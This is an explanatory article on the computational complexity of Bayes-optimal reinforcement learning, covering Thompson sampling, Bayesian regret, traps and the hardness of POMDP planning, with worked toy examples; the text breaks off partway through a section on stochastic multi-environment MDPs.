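# The computational complexity of Bayes-optimal reinforcement learning, and whether Thompson sampling and other approximations are safe

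## What are a Bayes-optimal agent and Thompson sampling?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting in an environment they do not fully know and can learn about only from the results of their actions. For example, an online shop earns most by suggesting what sells best, but it can find out what sells best only by suggesting products, some of which will sell poorly. Researchers call this the exploration–exploitation dilemma.

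In principle, Bayesian decision theory resolves the dilemma. The agent lists the environments it considers possible, assigns each a probability, and follows the plan with the highest average reward, weighted by those probabilities. Such an agent is Bayes-optimal, but nobody has a fast general method for finding the plan. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a popular shortcut. The agent picks one of the possible environments at random, in proportion to its probability, and behaves for a while as if that environment were the real one. This works well when the agent can recover from its errors, but both the shortcut and the theory behind it have problems when some errors are permanent.

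### Environments, policies and value

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a), here a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees which state it is in. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. The state includes the contents of a customer's cart and his willingness to keep shopping, an action is a suggestion, and the customer's response moves the shop to a new state. An MDP with a single state is called a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machines in a casino. The gambler's choices don't change the machines, so he only has to find out which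 one pays best.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on everything the agent has seen so far. An agent that already knows its MDP can act optimally using only the current state, but one that is still learning also needs the history as evidence about which MDP it is in.

Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times. This is usually done with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, where a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. He also interprets γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step, so an agent with discount factor γ expects the interaction to last about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Moving γ towards 1 makes the agent give more weight to later rewards, and much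 of the theory concerns the limit as γ approaches 1.

The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward. Multiplying the sum by 1 − γ keeps it between 0 and 1, so that an agent with a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a value of exactly 1. Write V(s) for the highest value that any policy can reach from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ { (1 − γ) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

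The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The agent's best choice is the action with the best combination of immediate reward and later value, assuming that it also chooses well later. One way to solve the equation is value iteration, which starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats until the values stop changing noticeably. Computers routinely do this for known MDPs of moderate size.

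### Beliefs about an unknown environment

Now suppose that the agent does not know P and R. A hypothesis is an environment that the agent considers possible, with every transition probability and reward specified. The prior is the probability distribution that the agent assigns to its hypotheses before seeing any data. The simplest case is a finite-list prior, an explicit list of K hypotheses with weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1.

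The agent updates the weights using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the new observation, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. Suppose hypothesis 1 has weight 0.4 and hypothesis 2 has weight 0.6, and the agent sees a transition that has probability 0.9 under hypothesis 1 and 0.3 under hypothesis 2. The products are 0.36 and 0.18, so the new weights are 2/3 and 1/3. These new weights are the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation.

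Much of the literature uses a prior over a continuum of hypotheses instead of a list. For transition probabilities, this prior is commonly a Dirichlet distribution, which the agent can represent with counts. For every state and action, the agent keeps one count per possible next state, and it predicts each next state with a probability equal to that state's share of the total. For example, if there are two possible next states and each has a count of 1, the agent gives each a probability of 1/2. If it then observes the first state, it adds one to that state's count, and the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3.

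The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward when the environment is drawn from the prior. For a finite list of hypotheses, it maximises the weighted sum w₁V₁ + … + w_K V_K, where Vᵢ is the value the policy earns if hypothesis i is true. Dimitrakakis (2011) points out in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* that this is not in general the best policy for the environment the agent is actually in. Only an agent that already knew the truth could follow that best policy. The Bayes-optimal agent does as well as its information allows, partly by collecting more information.

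A second misreading is to average the hypotheses into one "expected MDP" and plan in that. This usually produces a different policy, and often a worse one, because planning in the average environment assigns no value to finding out which candidate is the real one.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

There is a neat way to turn learning back into ordinary planning, and it goes back to work on "dual control" in the 1960s. Treat what the agent believes as part of its situation. A belief state is a pair (s, b), where s is the state of the environment and b is the current posterior. After an action, chance determines the next state s′, and Bayes' rule then fixes the next posterior b′ exactly. The belief states therefore form an MDP of their own, and the agent knows all its transition probabilities, even though it does not know the environment's. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, a doctoral dissertation,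 studied how to compute with this larger model, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. It has its own Bellman equation:

V(s, b) = maxₐ { (1 − γ) R(s, b, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) }

R(s, b, a) and P(s′ | s, b, a) are the averages of the hypotheses' rewards and transition probabilities, weighted by b. (If the rewards carry information about the environment, the sum runs over possible rewards as well as next states.) An optimal policy for this MDP is Bayes-optimal for the original problem.

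This equation differs from planning in the average environment only in the b′ at the end. If b′ were replaced with b, the agent would plan as if its beliefs would never change, and the equation would become the ordinary Bellman equation for the expected MDP. With b′, the value of an action includes both its immediate reward and any later reward the agent gains by making better choices with its updated posterior. Information adds to V the discounted amount by which it raises later rewards, which is zero if it would change no later decision. So the equation needs no separate "curiosity" term, and the designer doesn't have to guess how much exploration is enough.

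The new MDP can be very large, because the number of belief states can grow very rapidly as the agent looks further ahead. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, call the general problem intractable but note that bandits are an exception with relatively efficient solutions.

### Ten rounds with two options

In a small example, an agent chooses between options A and B in each of ten rounds. A always gives a reward of 0.5. With probability 0.4, B is a good machine that gives 1 in every round, and with probability 0.6 it is a dud that always gives 0. Rewards are not discounted, and the figures below are totals over the ten rounds. Trying B once reveals which kind of machine it is. If B is a dud, that try earns 0.5 less than A would have and has no further consequences.

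An agent that never tries B collects a total reward of 10 × 0.5 = 5.0. The expected-MDP planner also collects 5.0. It picks A because A's average reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.4, learns nothing, and so picks A again.

An agent that tries B first gets 10 if B is good. If B is a dud, it gets nothing in the first round, switches to A, and ends with 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. The expected total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 4.0 + 2.7 = 6.7.

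We can confirm that trying B first is Bayes-optimal by working backwards with the Bellman equation. With one round left and B still untried, A is better, 0.5 against 0.4, because there is no time left to use what the agent would learn. With two rounds left, trying B is better, with an expected total of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, against 1.0 for playing A twice. With all ten left, playing A once and trying B in the second round gives 0.5 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4.0 = 6.5, which is 0.2 less than the 6.7 from trying B first. This difference is the value of the information minus the immediate reward given up to get it. Knowing what B is raises the expected reward from the other nine rounds by 0.3, from 6.0 to 6.3, while trying B now lowers the immediate expected reward by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4.

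### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling skips this calculation. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random from the current posterior.
2. Compute the optimal policy for that hypothesis, as if it were certainly true.
3. Follow that policy for a while.
4. Update the posterior on what happened, and go back to the first step.

William Thompson proposed the idea for bandits in 1933, and Strens extended it to MDPs in 2000. The MDP version is now usually called posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL. In PSRL, time is divided into episodes of fixed length, and the agent draws one MDP from its posterior at the start of each episode.

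The second step saves computation because the agent solves one ordinary MDP per draw instead of the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The ordinary MDP has only the original states, without beliefs, so solving it is the routine problem described above. The agent explores because the draws are random. While the posterior is spread out, different draws lead to different actions, so the agent tries many things. As the posterior narrows, the draws become more alike and the agent's choices become more consistent. In a bandit, the agent chooses each option with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best one, which is why an older name for the method is probability matching.

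Within each draw, a Thompson sampler plans as though it had nothing left to learn, so it cannot deliberately choose an action whose only benefit is information, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out. Suppose the machines in the example had a label showing whether B is good, and reading it took one round and paid nothing. Reading the label would waste a round under either hypothesis the agent might draw, so a Thompson sampler would never read it, however useful the information.

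Suppose the agent in the example without the label makes a fresh draw each round. Until it has tried B, it draws "B is good" with probability 0.4 and tries B, and otherwise plays A. If B is good, the agent first plays A for an average of 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 1.49 rounds and loses half a point in each, so its average total is about 10 − 0.75 = 9.25. If B is a dud, the agent almost certainly tries it once and loses half a point, which leaves about 4.50. (The chance that it never tries B in the ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%.) The expected total is 0.4 × 9.25 + 0.6 × 4.50 ≈ 6.4.

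So Thompson sampling gets most of the benefit of exploration, and almost all of the 0.3 it loses comes from delay in trying B. It also ignores how many rounds remain, so an agent that reaches the tenth and final round without having tried B will still try it with probability 0.4, even though it can no longer use what it learns.

The agent's expected total depends heavily on how long it keeps each draw. If it makes one draw and follows the resulting policy for all ten rounds, as PSRL would if the ten rounds formed a single episode, it plays B throughout with probability 0.4 and A throughout with probability 0.6. Its expected total is then 0.4 × (0.4 × 10) + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6, which is worse than never exploring. The table compares the four policies with an agent that knows from the start whether B is good. That agent collects 10 if B is good and 5 if it isn't, for an average of 7.0.

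| Policy | Expected total | Shortfall against the informed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Try B first, then keep the better option (Bayes-optimal) | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Thompson sampling, fresh draw each round | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Never try B | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Thompson sampling, one draw for all ten rounds | 4.6 | 2.4 |

A single toy problem is weak evidence, and the order of the middle rows can reverse. Dimitrakakis compared methods over the first 1,000 steps of a standard test problem, a chain of five states with the largest reward at the far end. Thompson sampling collected less total reward than an agent that planned in the expected MDP and revised its plan at every step. The expected-MDP agent often got stuck with a mediocre policy, but the Thompson sampler explored far too much. Basing each plan on several draws instead of one steadily improved the result.

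### Regret, traps and learnable priors

The last column of the table is an instance of Bayesian regret: the expected shortfall, under the prior, against an agent that knows the true environment. For a finite list it is the weighted sum of the differences between the best value possible in each hypothesis and the value the policy earns there. The informed agent's score does not depend on the policy, so maximising expected reward and minimising Bayesian regret are the same thing. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret there is, though that need not be zero. (A different tradition, which Murphy contrasts with the Bayesian one, does without a prior and tries to keep regret small in the worst environment of some class.)

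In the two-option problem, the regret of 0.3 comes entirely from one wasted round. If the game continues forever, with discount factor γ and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret of trying B first becomes 0.3 × (1 − γ), which is very small for a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1. A prior is learnable if there are policies whose Bayesian regret tends to zero as γ tends to 1. The policy can depend on γ, so a more patient agent can experiment for longer. When a prior gives positive weight to every hypothesis on a finite list, learnability means that the regret must tend to zero under each hypothesis, because regret is never negative and so cannot cancel out across hypotheses.

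Not every prior is learnable. The explainer *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a minimal counterexample with two environments. In one, a certain first move takes the agent to Heaven, where it does as well as possible in every later round, and any other first move takes it to Hell, where it does as badly as possible forever. In the other environment, the destinations are swapped. The agent has to move before it has any evidence about which environment it is in. If the prior gives the environments weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the best the agent can do is choose a move that leads to Heaven in the more likely one, and it still ends up in Hell with probability 0.4. Its regret therefore tends to 0.4, not 0, as γ tends to 1.

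The wrong first move is a trap, an action that loses long-run value that no later action can recover. Definitions vary slightly, but a wasted round on option B is clearly not a trap. A prior can be learnable even when there are traps. For example, if a notice at the start shows which way Heaven lies, the agent can spend a round reading it and then avoid the trap. The value lost by spending that round approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

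When a prior is unlearnable, no agent's regret tends to zero, so vanishing regret is no use as a standard of good behaviour. Bayes-optimality is still well-defined when there are traps, as the LessWrong forum post *Computational complexity of RL with traps* points out. In the Heaven-and-Hell problem, for example, a Bayes-optimal agent correctly takes the action with the better odds. The concern is then whether any agent could compute the Bayes-optimal policy.

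### What counts as a fast algorithm

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. It mostly studies yes-or-no questions, which for planning typically take the form "is there a policy with value at least v?" The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Each class includes the one before. Most researchers believe that all three are different, but nobody has proved it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial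 time, and complete for the class if it is also a member. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. Hardness describes the worst case, so particular instances of a hard problem may be easy.

Whether Bayesian reinforcement learning is computationally feasible depends on what counts as the input. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* uses a deliberately modest standard called weak feasibility. The prior is a finite list of MDPs, each written out in full, and the running time must be polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and listed hypotheses. The standard is weak because realistic environments have far too many states to write out. For example, a panel of 100 on–off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ settings. In practice, an algorithm that is only weakly feasible can handle a small number of small MDPs. According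 to the post, PSRL meets the standard when there are no traps, in the sense that it runs in polynomial time and its shortfall from the Bayes-optimal value goes to zero as γ tends to 1.

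## Why is exact Bayes-optimal planning intractable?

Planning in a known MDP is computationally easy. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) explains how to write the task as a linear program, which computers can solve in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of digits in the probabilities and rewards. In practice, people usually prefer simpler methods such as value iteration, where one round takes roughly S²A operations for S states and A actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.99, 299 rounds bring every value to within 0.05 of the truth. That takes about 3 billion operations, or a few seconds on a laptop.

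An agent that doesn't know its MDP could run the same algorithm on the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The algorithm would be correct, but the number of belief states is usually far too large.

### How fast the belief tree grows

The agent's possible futures form a tree. The root is the current belief state, and each branch is an action together with one of its possible results. The tree grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps the agent plans ahead (Dimitrakakis, 2018, *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search*).

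In a small MDP with two states, two actions, known rewards and a separate Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair, every step has four possible continuations (two actions times two next states), so there are 4ⁿ different histories of n steps. Many of these histories lead to the same belief, because the posterior depends only on eight transition counts, not on the order of events. The table gives the number of histories and the number of distinct beliefs after exactly n steps from a known starting state.

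| Steps | Histories | Distinct belief states |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 264 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4,625 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 128,094 |

Merging identical beliefs therefore saves a huge amount of work here. For long horizons, the number of distinct belief states grows only like n⁶, which is polynomial, but the exponent depends on the size of the MDP. In general it is S²A − S, because the S²A counts satisfy S constraints (they add up to n, and the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, apart from the first and last states). With 10 states and 4 actions, the exponent is 390. After only 20 steps, this MDP has at least 45 trillion distinct belief states.

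An agent with a discount factor γ close to 1 must also plan far ahead. If it plans for k steps and ignores everything afterwards, it loses at most γᵏ in value. To keep this loss below 0.05 with γ = 0.99, it must plan 299 steps ahead. Even in the two-state MDP, the last step alone then has about half a trillion distinct belief states. Dimitrakakis shows that the agent can stop planning somewhat earlier once it has a lot of data, because each new observation then barely changes its estimates.

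Dirichlet counts are also a convenient special case. With a richer prior, just predicting the next state can take a lot of computation, because the agent has to average over the posterior and there may be no formula for the average. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) gives this as a second reason, besides the number of belief states, why exact planning is intractable even when the environment has very few states.

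None of this proves that the problem is hard, because an algorithm might find the best first action without visiting most of the tree. Ruling that out, even assuming an unproven conjecture, takes an argument about all possible algorithms.

### The unknown environment as a hidden state

The standard argument concerns a more general problem, the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the state directly. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state, such as a noisy sensor reading, and uses Bayes' rule to update its probability for each state it might be in.

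Bayesian reinforcement learning is a special case of POMDP planning. The hidden state is a pair (s, i), where s is the ordinary state and i is the number of the true hypothesis. A random draw from the prior fixes i at the start, and i never changes. Each action moves s according to the transition probabilities of hypothesis i, and the agent observes s but not i. With K hypotheses and S ordinary states, this POMDP has K × S states, and the agent's belief about them contains the same information as the belief state (s, b). Any algorithm that solves POMDPs would therefore find Bayes-optimal policies for priors over a finite list of hypotheses.

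There is probably no fast algorithm for POMDPs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the agent has partial observations, NP-complete when it has no observations, and P-complete when it sees the full state. (P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, but running many processors in parallel probably can't speed them up much.) Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, note that the PSPACE result assumes the input is at least as long as the number of steps. If the input gives the horizon as an ordinary number, a few digits can represent an enormous number of steps, and the exact complexity of that version is unknown as far as they are aware.

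### From logical formulas to hidden states

The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into POMDPs. An example of such a formula is "there is a value of x₁ such that, for every value of x₂, both clauses are true", where each variable is true or false and each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". We can think of the formula as a game in which one player sets the "there is" variables and an opponent sets the "for every" variables. The formula is true if the first player can make every clause true whatever the opponent does. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

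Given a formula with m clauses, we can build a POMDP that works as follows:

1. At the start, a random draw selects one of the m clauses. The agent doesn't see which.
2. The process goes through the variables in order. The agent chooses the value of each "there is" variable. A coin flip sets each "for every" variable, and the agent sees the result.
3. The hidden state keeps track of whether the selected clause is true yet.
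4. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the selected clause is true and 0 otherwise.

If the formula is true, the agent can make every clause true however the coins land, so it can get an expected reward of 1. If the formula is false, every policy has some sequence of coin flips that leaves a clause false, and the random draw might have selected that clause, so the best expected reward is below 1. A fast algorithm for deciding whether a POMDP has a policy with value 1 could therefore also decide whether the formula is true, and so could solve every problem in PSPACE.

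For example, the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" are both true exactly when the variables differ. If the agent has to choose x₁ before the coin sets x₂, the two values match half the time. When they match, one clause is false, and the draw selected it with probability 1/2, so the expected reward is 3/4. If the coin comes first, the agent can choose the opposite value and get a reward of 1 every time. With many variables, the agent has to plan for every combination of coin flips without ever knowing which clause was selected.

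### Why this doesn't settle the Bayesian case

The reduction doesn't carry over directly to Bayesian reinforcement learning, where the agent sees the whole state of the MDP. The hidden clause resembles an unknown environment, since a random draw fixes it at the start and it never changes. But the POMDP also hides a record of whether the clause is true yet, which can change. If this record were part of the MDP's state, the agent could watch it change and learn which clause it is dealing with. Without the record in the state, the final reward would depend on the whole history, and the environment would no longer be an MDP.

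A hard class of problems can contain easy ones, as POMDPs contain ordinary MDPs. Some problems in which the agent is uncertain which MDP it is in are also easy. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) describes one with two possible MDPs that differ only in their rewards. The agent's posterior is then a single number, the probability of the first MDP, so a planner can divide the range from 0 to 1 into a fine grid and solve the problem on the grid. The number of grid points this method needs grows exponentially with the number of hypotheses, but that doesn't rule out a faster method. Showing that Bayes-optimal planning is hard therefore requires a separate proof, even when the list of possible environments is finite.

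### Settling for a good policy

For general POMDPs, settling for a good policy instead of an optimal one doesn't make planning much easier. The reduction above doesn't prove this, because a false formula might fail for only one sequence of coin flips out of billions. The best expected reward would then be just below 1, and only a very precise approximation could distinguish it from 1.

Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) closed this gap in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They showed that, for any fixed fraction below 100%, a polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed to estimate the highest expected total reward to within that fraction of its true value exists if and only if P = PSPACE. Their proof uses a 1992 theorem of Shamir's to start from formulas where the agent can win either almost every time or almost never, so a rough estimate is enough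 to tell the two cases apart. For absolute error, Golowich and colleagues similarly report that it is PSPACE-hard to compute the highest expected total reward to within a fixed constant when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

These results again describe the worst case, and Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms may still find excellent policies for many particular POMDPs.

Another option is to search only among simple policies. A memoryless policy chooses its action using only the latest observation. Lusena and colleagues show that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a fixed fraction of the best memoryless policy, or even find one at least as good as the average. Memoryless policies also suit a learning agent poorly, because they ignore past evidence about which environment is the true one. Policies with a short description can use some memory,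 but finding the best of them is also hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains NP and lies within PSPACE.

### Policies too large to write down

The optimal policy might be too large to write down, even if someone with unlimited computing power could work it out in advance. A complete policy specifies an action for every possible sequence of observations. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are more than 10²⁰ sequences.

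A short rule can sometimes replace a long table, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this is probably impossible in general. Even after an arbitrary amount of advance computation, there is most likely no way to store an optimal policy in polynomial memory and compute each action from it in polynomial time.

Golowich and colleagues extended this to near-optimal policies and to descriptions of quasipolynomial length, which means 2 to the power (log n)ᶜ for a POMDP of size n and some constant c. This grows faster than any polynomial when c is above 1, but much more slowly than an exponential. A polynomial-time program must be able to read the description and the history so far and output the next action. They prove that if every POMDP had a near-optimal policy with such a description, the exponential hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity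 classes for exponential-time problems, where each level allows one more alternation of "there is" and "for every". If it collapsed, the levels above the second would contain no additional problems, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

The proof uses the short description of a good policy as evidence that a POMDP has a high value. A randomised algorithm could check this evidence by simulating the policy many times and averaging the rewards. Since POMDPs can encode any problem in PSPACE, every "yes" answer in PSPACE would then have a fairly short proof that a randomised algorithm could check, which leads to the collapse.

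The same paper also gives a positive result for POMDPs in which different beliefs about the hidden state always predict noticeably different observations. For example, a sensor might report the true state half the time and a random state otherwise. In these POMDPs, evidence from the distant past soon stops mattering, so a policy can be near-optimal using only a short window of recent actions and observations. Golowich and colleagues use this to find such a policy in quasipolynomial time.

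Bayesian reinforcement learning doesn't meet the condition as stated above. Each observation is just the agent's current state, so a single observation can't distinguish two hypotheses that place the agent in the same state. The agent has to learn from transitions, and because the true hypothesis never changes, an old transition can be as informative as a recent one.

### Planning without a final step

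Exact planning in POMDPs, already hard with a finite horizon, becomes impossible with an infinite one. Brice and colleagues cite a theorem by Madani, Hanks and Condon that computing the exact value is undecidable, with or without discounting. No algorithm can therefore compute it correctly for every POMDP, however long it runs.

With discounting, the difficulty lies only in getting an exact answer. Suppose we want to know whether some policy has a value of at least 0.6. We can always solve the problem for the first k steps in principle, because there are finitely many histories. Later rewards can add at most γᵏ, so this gives us an interval of width γᵏ that contains the optimal value. If the optimal value is 0.61, the interval will lie entirely above 0.6 once k is large enough. But if it is exactly 0.6, the interval will contain 0.6 for every k, so increasing k will never settle the question.

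Someone who needs the value only to within 0.05 can stop as soon as γᵏ falls below 0.05. Undecidability therefore doesn't prevent approximate planning with discounting, although the truncated problem may take far too long to solve. This method doesn't work without discounting, because rewards in the distant future can count as much as rewards now.

### The exception: independent bandits

We can solve one important family of Bayesian problems exactly without searching the joint belief tree. In the 1970s, John Gittins found an optimal policy for discounted multi-armed bandits with independent arms. The agent gives each arm a score, now called its Gittins index, and always plays the arm with the highest score. An arm's index depends only on the agent's beliefs about that arm and on the discount factor.

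One way to define the index is to imagine that the agent can give up on the arm at any time and receive a fixed payment λ in every later round. The index is the value of λ that makes the agent indifferent between taking the payment immediately and trying the arm first. Take option B from the earlier example, which always pays 1 with probability 0.4 and always pays 0 otherwise. Trying B gives an expected reward of 0.4 now. From the next round on, the agent gets 1 per round if B is good and falls back on λ if it isn't. The agent is indifferent when

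λ = (1 − γ) × 0.4 + γ × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × λ),

which gives λ = 0.4 / (1 − 0.6γ). If γ is 0, the index is just the average reward of 0.4. It rises to 0.57 when γ = 0.5 and to 0.87 when γ = 0.9. Option A always pays 0.5, so its index is 0.5, and an agent should try B first whenever γ is above 1/3. Guez and colleagues mention the Gittins index as a clear illustration of how a more patient agent finds it worthwhile to explore more.

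The Gittins index greatly reduces the computation because the agent can analyse each slot machine separately, without considering combinations of machines. Suppose there are ten machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out, and the agent counts wins and losses for each. After 20 plays in total, there are about 69 billion possible sets of counts for the ten machines together, compared with only 231 for a single machine played at most 20 times.

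This works because an arm doesn't change while the agent plays the others. Putting off an arm only delays its rewards, so the agent can evaluate each arm separately. The arms must also be independent, so that playing one gives no information about another. A label that reveals whether B is good would break this condition, because reading it changes the agent's beliefs about B.

An MDP generally breaks the first condition even when the agent's beliefs about different actions are independent. If we treat each state-action pair as an arm with its own Dirichlet counts, the agent can play only the arms available in its current state, and each action may move it to a state with different arms. To try a promising action elsewhere, the agent first has to get there, and what it does now might mean that getting there takes a long time, sacrifices reward or is impossible.

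## How does the problem change when the prior is a finite list of environments?

If the prior covers a finite list of K fully specified MDPs, the agent is uncertain only about which one it is in, so its posterior is K probabilities that add up to 1.

Brunskill (2012) argues in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* that many problems naturally have a finite list of possible environments. For example, a company may know how several types of customer behave without knowing which type a new customer is. Brunskill also tested a grid game in which the agent has to kill a monster before it dies or falls into a pit, with 3,840 possible arrangements of the monster and the pits. An off-the-shelf POMDP solver, set to a tolerance of 0.001, found a policy that scored 0.656 on average, compared with 0.478 for a method that adds a reward bonus for trying actions with uncertain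 effects.

A list of thousands of environments can be manageable. The worst-case complexity depends heavily on whether the environments involve chance and whether K, the number of environments, is fixed or can grow with the rest of the input.

Several groups of researchers have studied this model separately and given it different names. Researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that systems behave correctly, call it a multiple-environment MDP. Machine learning researchers often call it a latent MDP, and *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) lists other names, including hidden-model, contextual and multi-model MDPs.

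### Deterministic environments

An environment is deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state and reward. If every environment on the list is deterministic, each observation either matches a hypothesis's prediction or contradicts it. Bayes' rule gives the contradicted hypotheses a weight of zero and keeps the others in their original proportions, so the posterior depends only on which hypotheses remain. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an observation eliminates the first hypothesis, the other two end up with 0.6 and 0.4.

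If the prior is a list of K deterministic environments, policies can be small. Under a deterministic policy, each environment produces exactly one history, so the policy needs instructions for at most K histories. These histories form a tree with at most K leaves, which branches only where the environments consistent with the history so far would produce different outcomes. With 50 environments and 20 steps, a complete policy contains at most 1,000 actions.

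To prove that some policy has a value of at least v, we can write down its tree, simulate it under each hypothesis and average the results using the prior weights. This takes polynomial time, so deciding whether such a policy exists is in NP. The argument also works for an infinite horizon with discounting, because some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the set of surviving hypotheses. Between eliminations, an agent following that policy either visits each state at most once or loops forever, so about K × S steps are enough to describe each history.

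*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for finite horizons. The agent may see only part of the state, and its score is its expected reward in the worst environment on the list. The problem is still in NP if everything is deterministic. The proof uses Michael Littman's 1996 result that deterministic POMDPs have optimal policies that can be written as small trees.

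We can also compute the Bayes-optimal policy directly. Let V(s, B) be the highest expected value from state s when B is the set of surviving hypotheses. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, B) = maxₐ Σ (wᵢ / w(B)) { (1 − γ) Rᵢ(s, a) + γ V(sᵢ, Bᵢ) }

The sum runs over the hypotheses i in B, and w(B) is their total prior weight. The next state under hypothesis i is sᵢ, and Bᵢ contains the hypotheses in B that predict the same next state and reward as i.

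The algorithm starts with the sets that contain one hypothesis, which are ordinary known MDPs, then handles the pairs, the triples and so on. An action on which all the hypotheses in B agree leaves the set unchanged. Any other action leads to smaller sets, whose values the algorithm has already computed. The algorithm therefore solves one MDP with S states for each of the 2ᴷ − 1 sets, which is 1,023 MDPs for K = 10, about a million for K = 20 and about 10¹⁵ for K = 50. The running time is polynomial in S and A for any fixed K, but exponential in K.

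### Optimal decision trees

The computation needed to find the exact optimum probably grows exponentially with K, even when the agent can recover from every mistake. The difficulty comes from the optimal decision tree problem. For example, a doctor has a list of K possible diseases with their probabilities, and a set of tests whose result for each disease is known in advance. The doctor must identify the disease using as few tests as possible on average, and can choose each test based on the earlier results. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that this problem is NP-hard.

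A closely related problem gives a short proof for Bayes-optimal agents. Suppose an online shop suggests one product per round to a customer of unknown type. There are 3q types, all equally likely. Each product appeals to exactly three types, and each type likes at least one product. Every time the shop suggests a product the customer likes, he buys it and the shop gets a reward of 1. He never buys anything else.

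Once a product sells, the shop can suggest it forever and earn the maximum from then on. So a policy is just an order in which to try products until one sells. If the first sale comes after t failures, the value is γᵗ.

Each suggestion can succeed with at most three types that all earlier suggestions missed. The best conceivable order reaches three new types in every round and has an expected value of

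(1 + γ + … + γ^(q−1)) / q

An order achieves this only if it begins with q products that divide the customer types into non-overlapping groups of three. Deciding whether such products exist is exact cover by 3-sets, a standard NP-complete problem. An algorithm that computed the Bayes-optimal value would solve this problem, so computing that value is NP-hard.

For example, suppose there are six types, and product A appeals to types 1, 2 and 3, product B to types 4, 5 and 6, and product C to types 2, 3 and 4. With γ = 0.9, trying A and then B gives an expected value of 0.95. Starting with C gives at most 0.935, because the shop might then have to try both other products. The best order is obvious with six types, but it may not be with hundreds of types and overlapping products.

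The shop's problem is a bandit, since it has only one state. The Gittins index doesn't solve it because the arms aren't independent. A customer who refuses one product gives evidence about whether he will like the others.

The problem also has no traps. A bad suggestion wastes only one round, so it is easy to get close to the optimum. With N products, the shop can try them in any order and fail at most N − 1 times, so its value is at least γ^(N−1). For 10 products and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.91, and it tends to 1 as γ does. Only the exact optimum is hard to compute here, whereas with traps even approximating it can be hard.

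### When chance is involved

If transitions are random, an observation can make a hypothesis less likely without ruling it out. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two card games.

In the missing-card game, the deck is a standard pack of 52 with one card removed. On each turn, the agent can either look at the top card, which is then shuffled back into the deck, or end the game by guessing which card is missing. Each card it sees for the first time eliminates one hypothesis. If it keeps looking until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, its guess is certain to be right. It could go on forever without seeing all 51, but the probability of this is zero.

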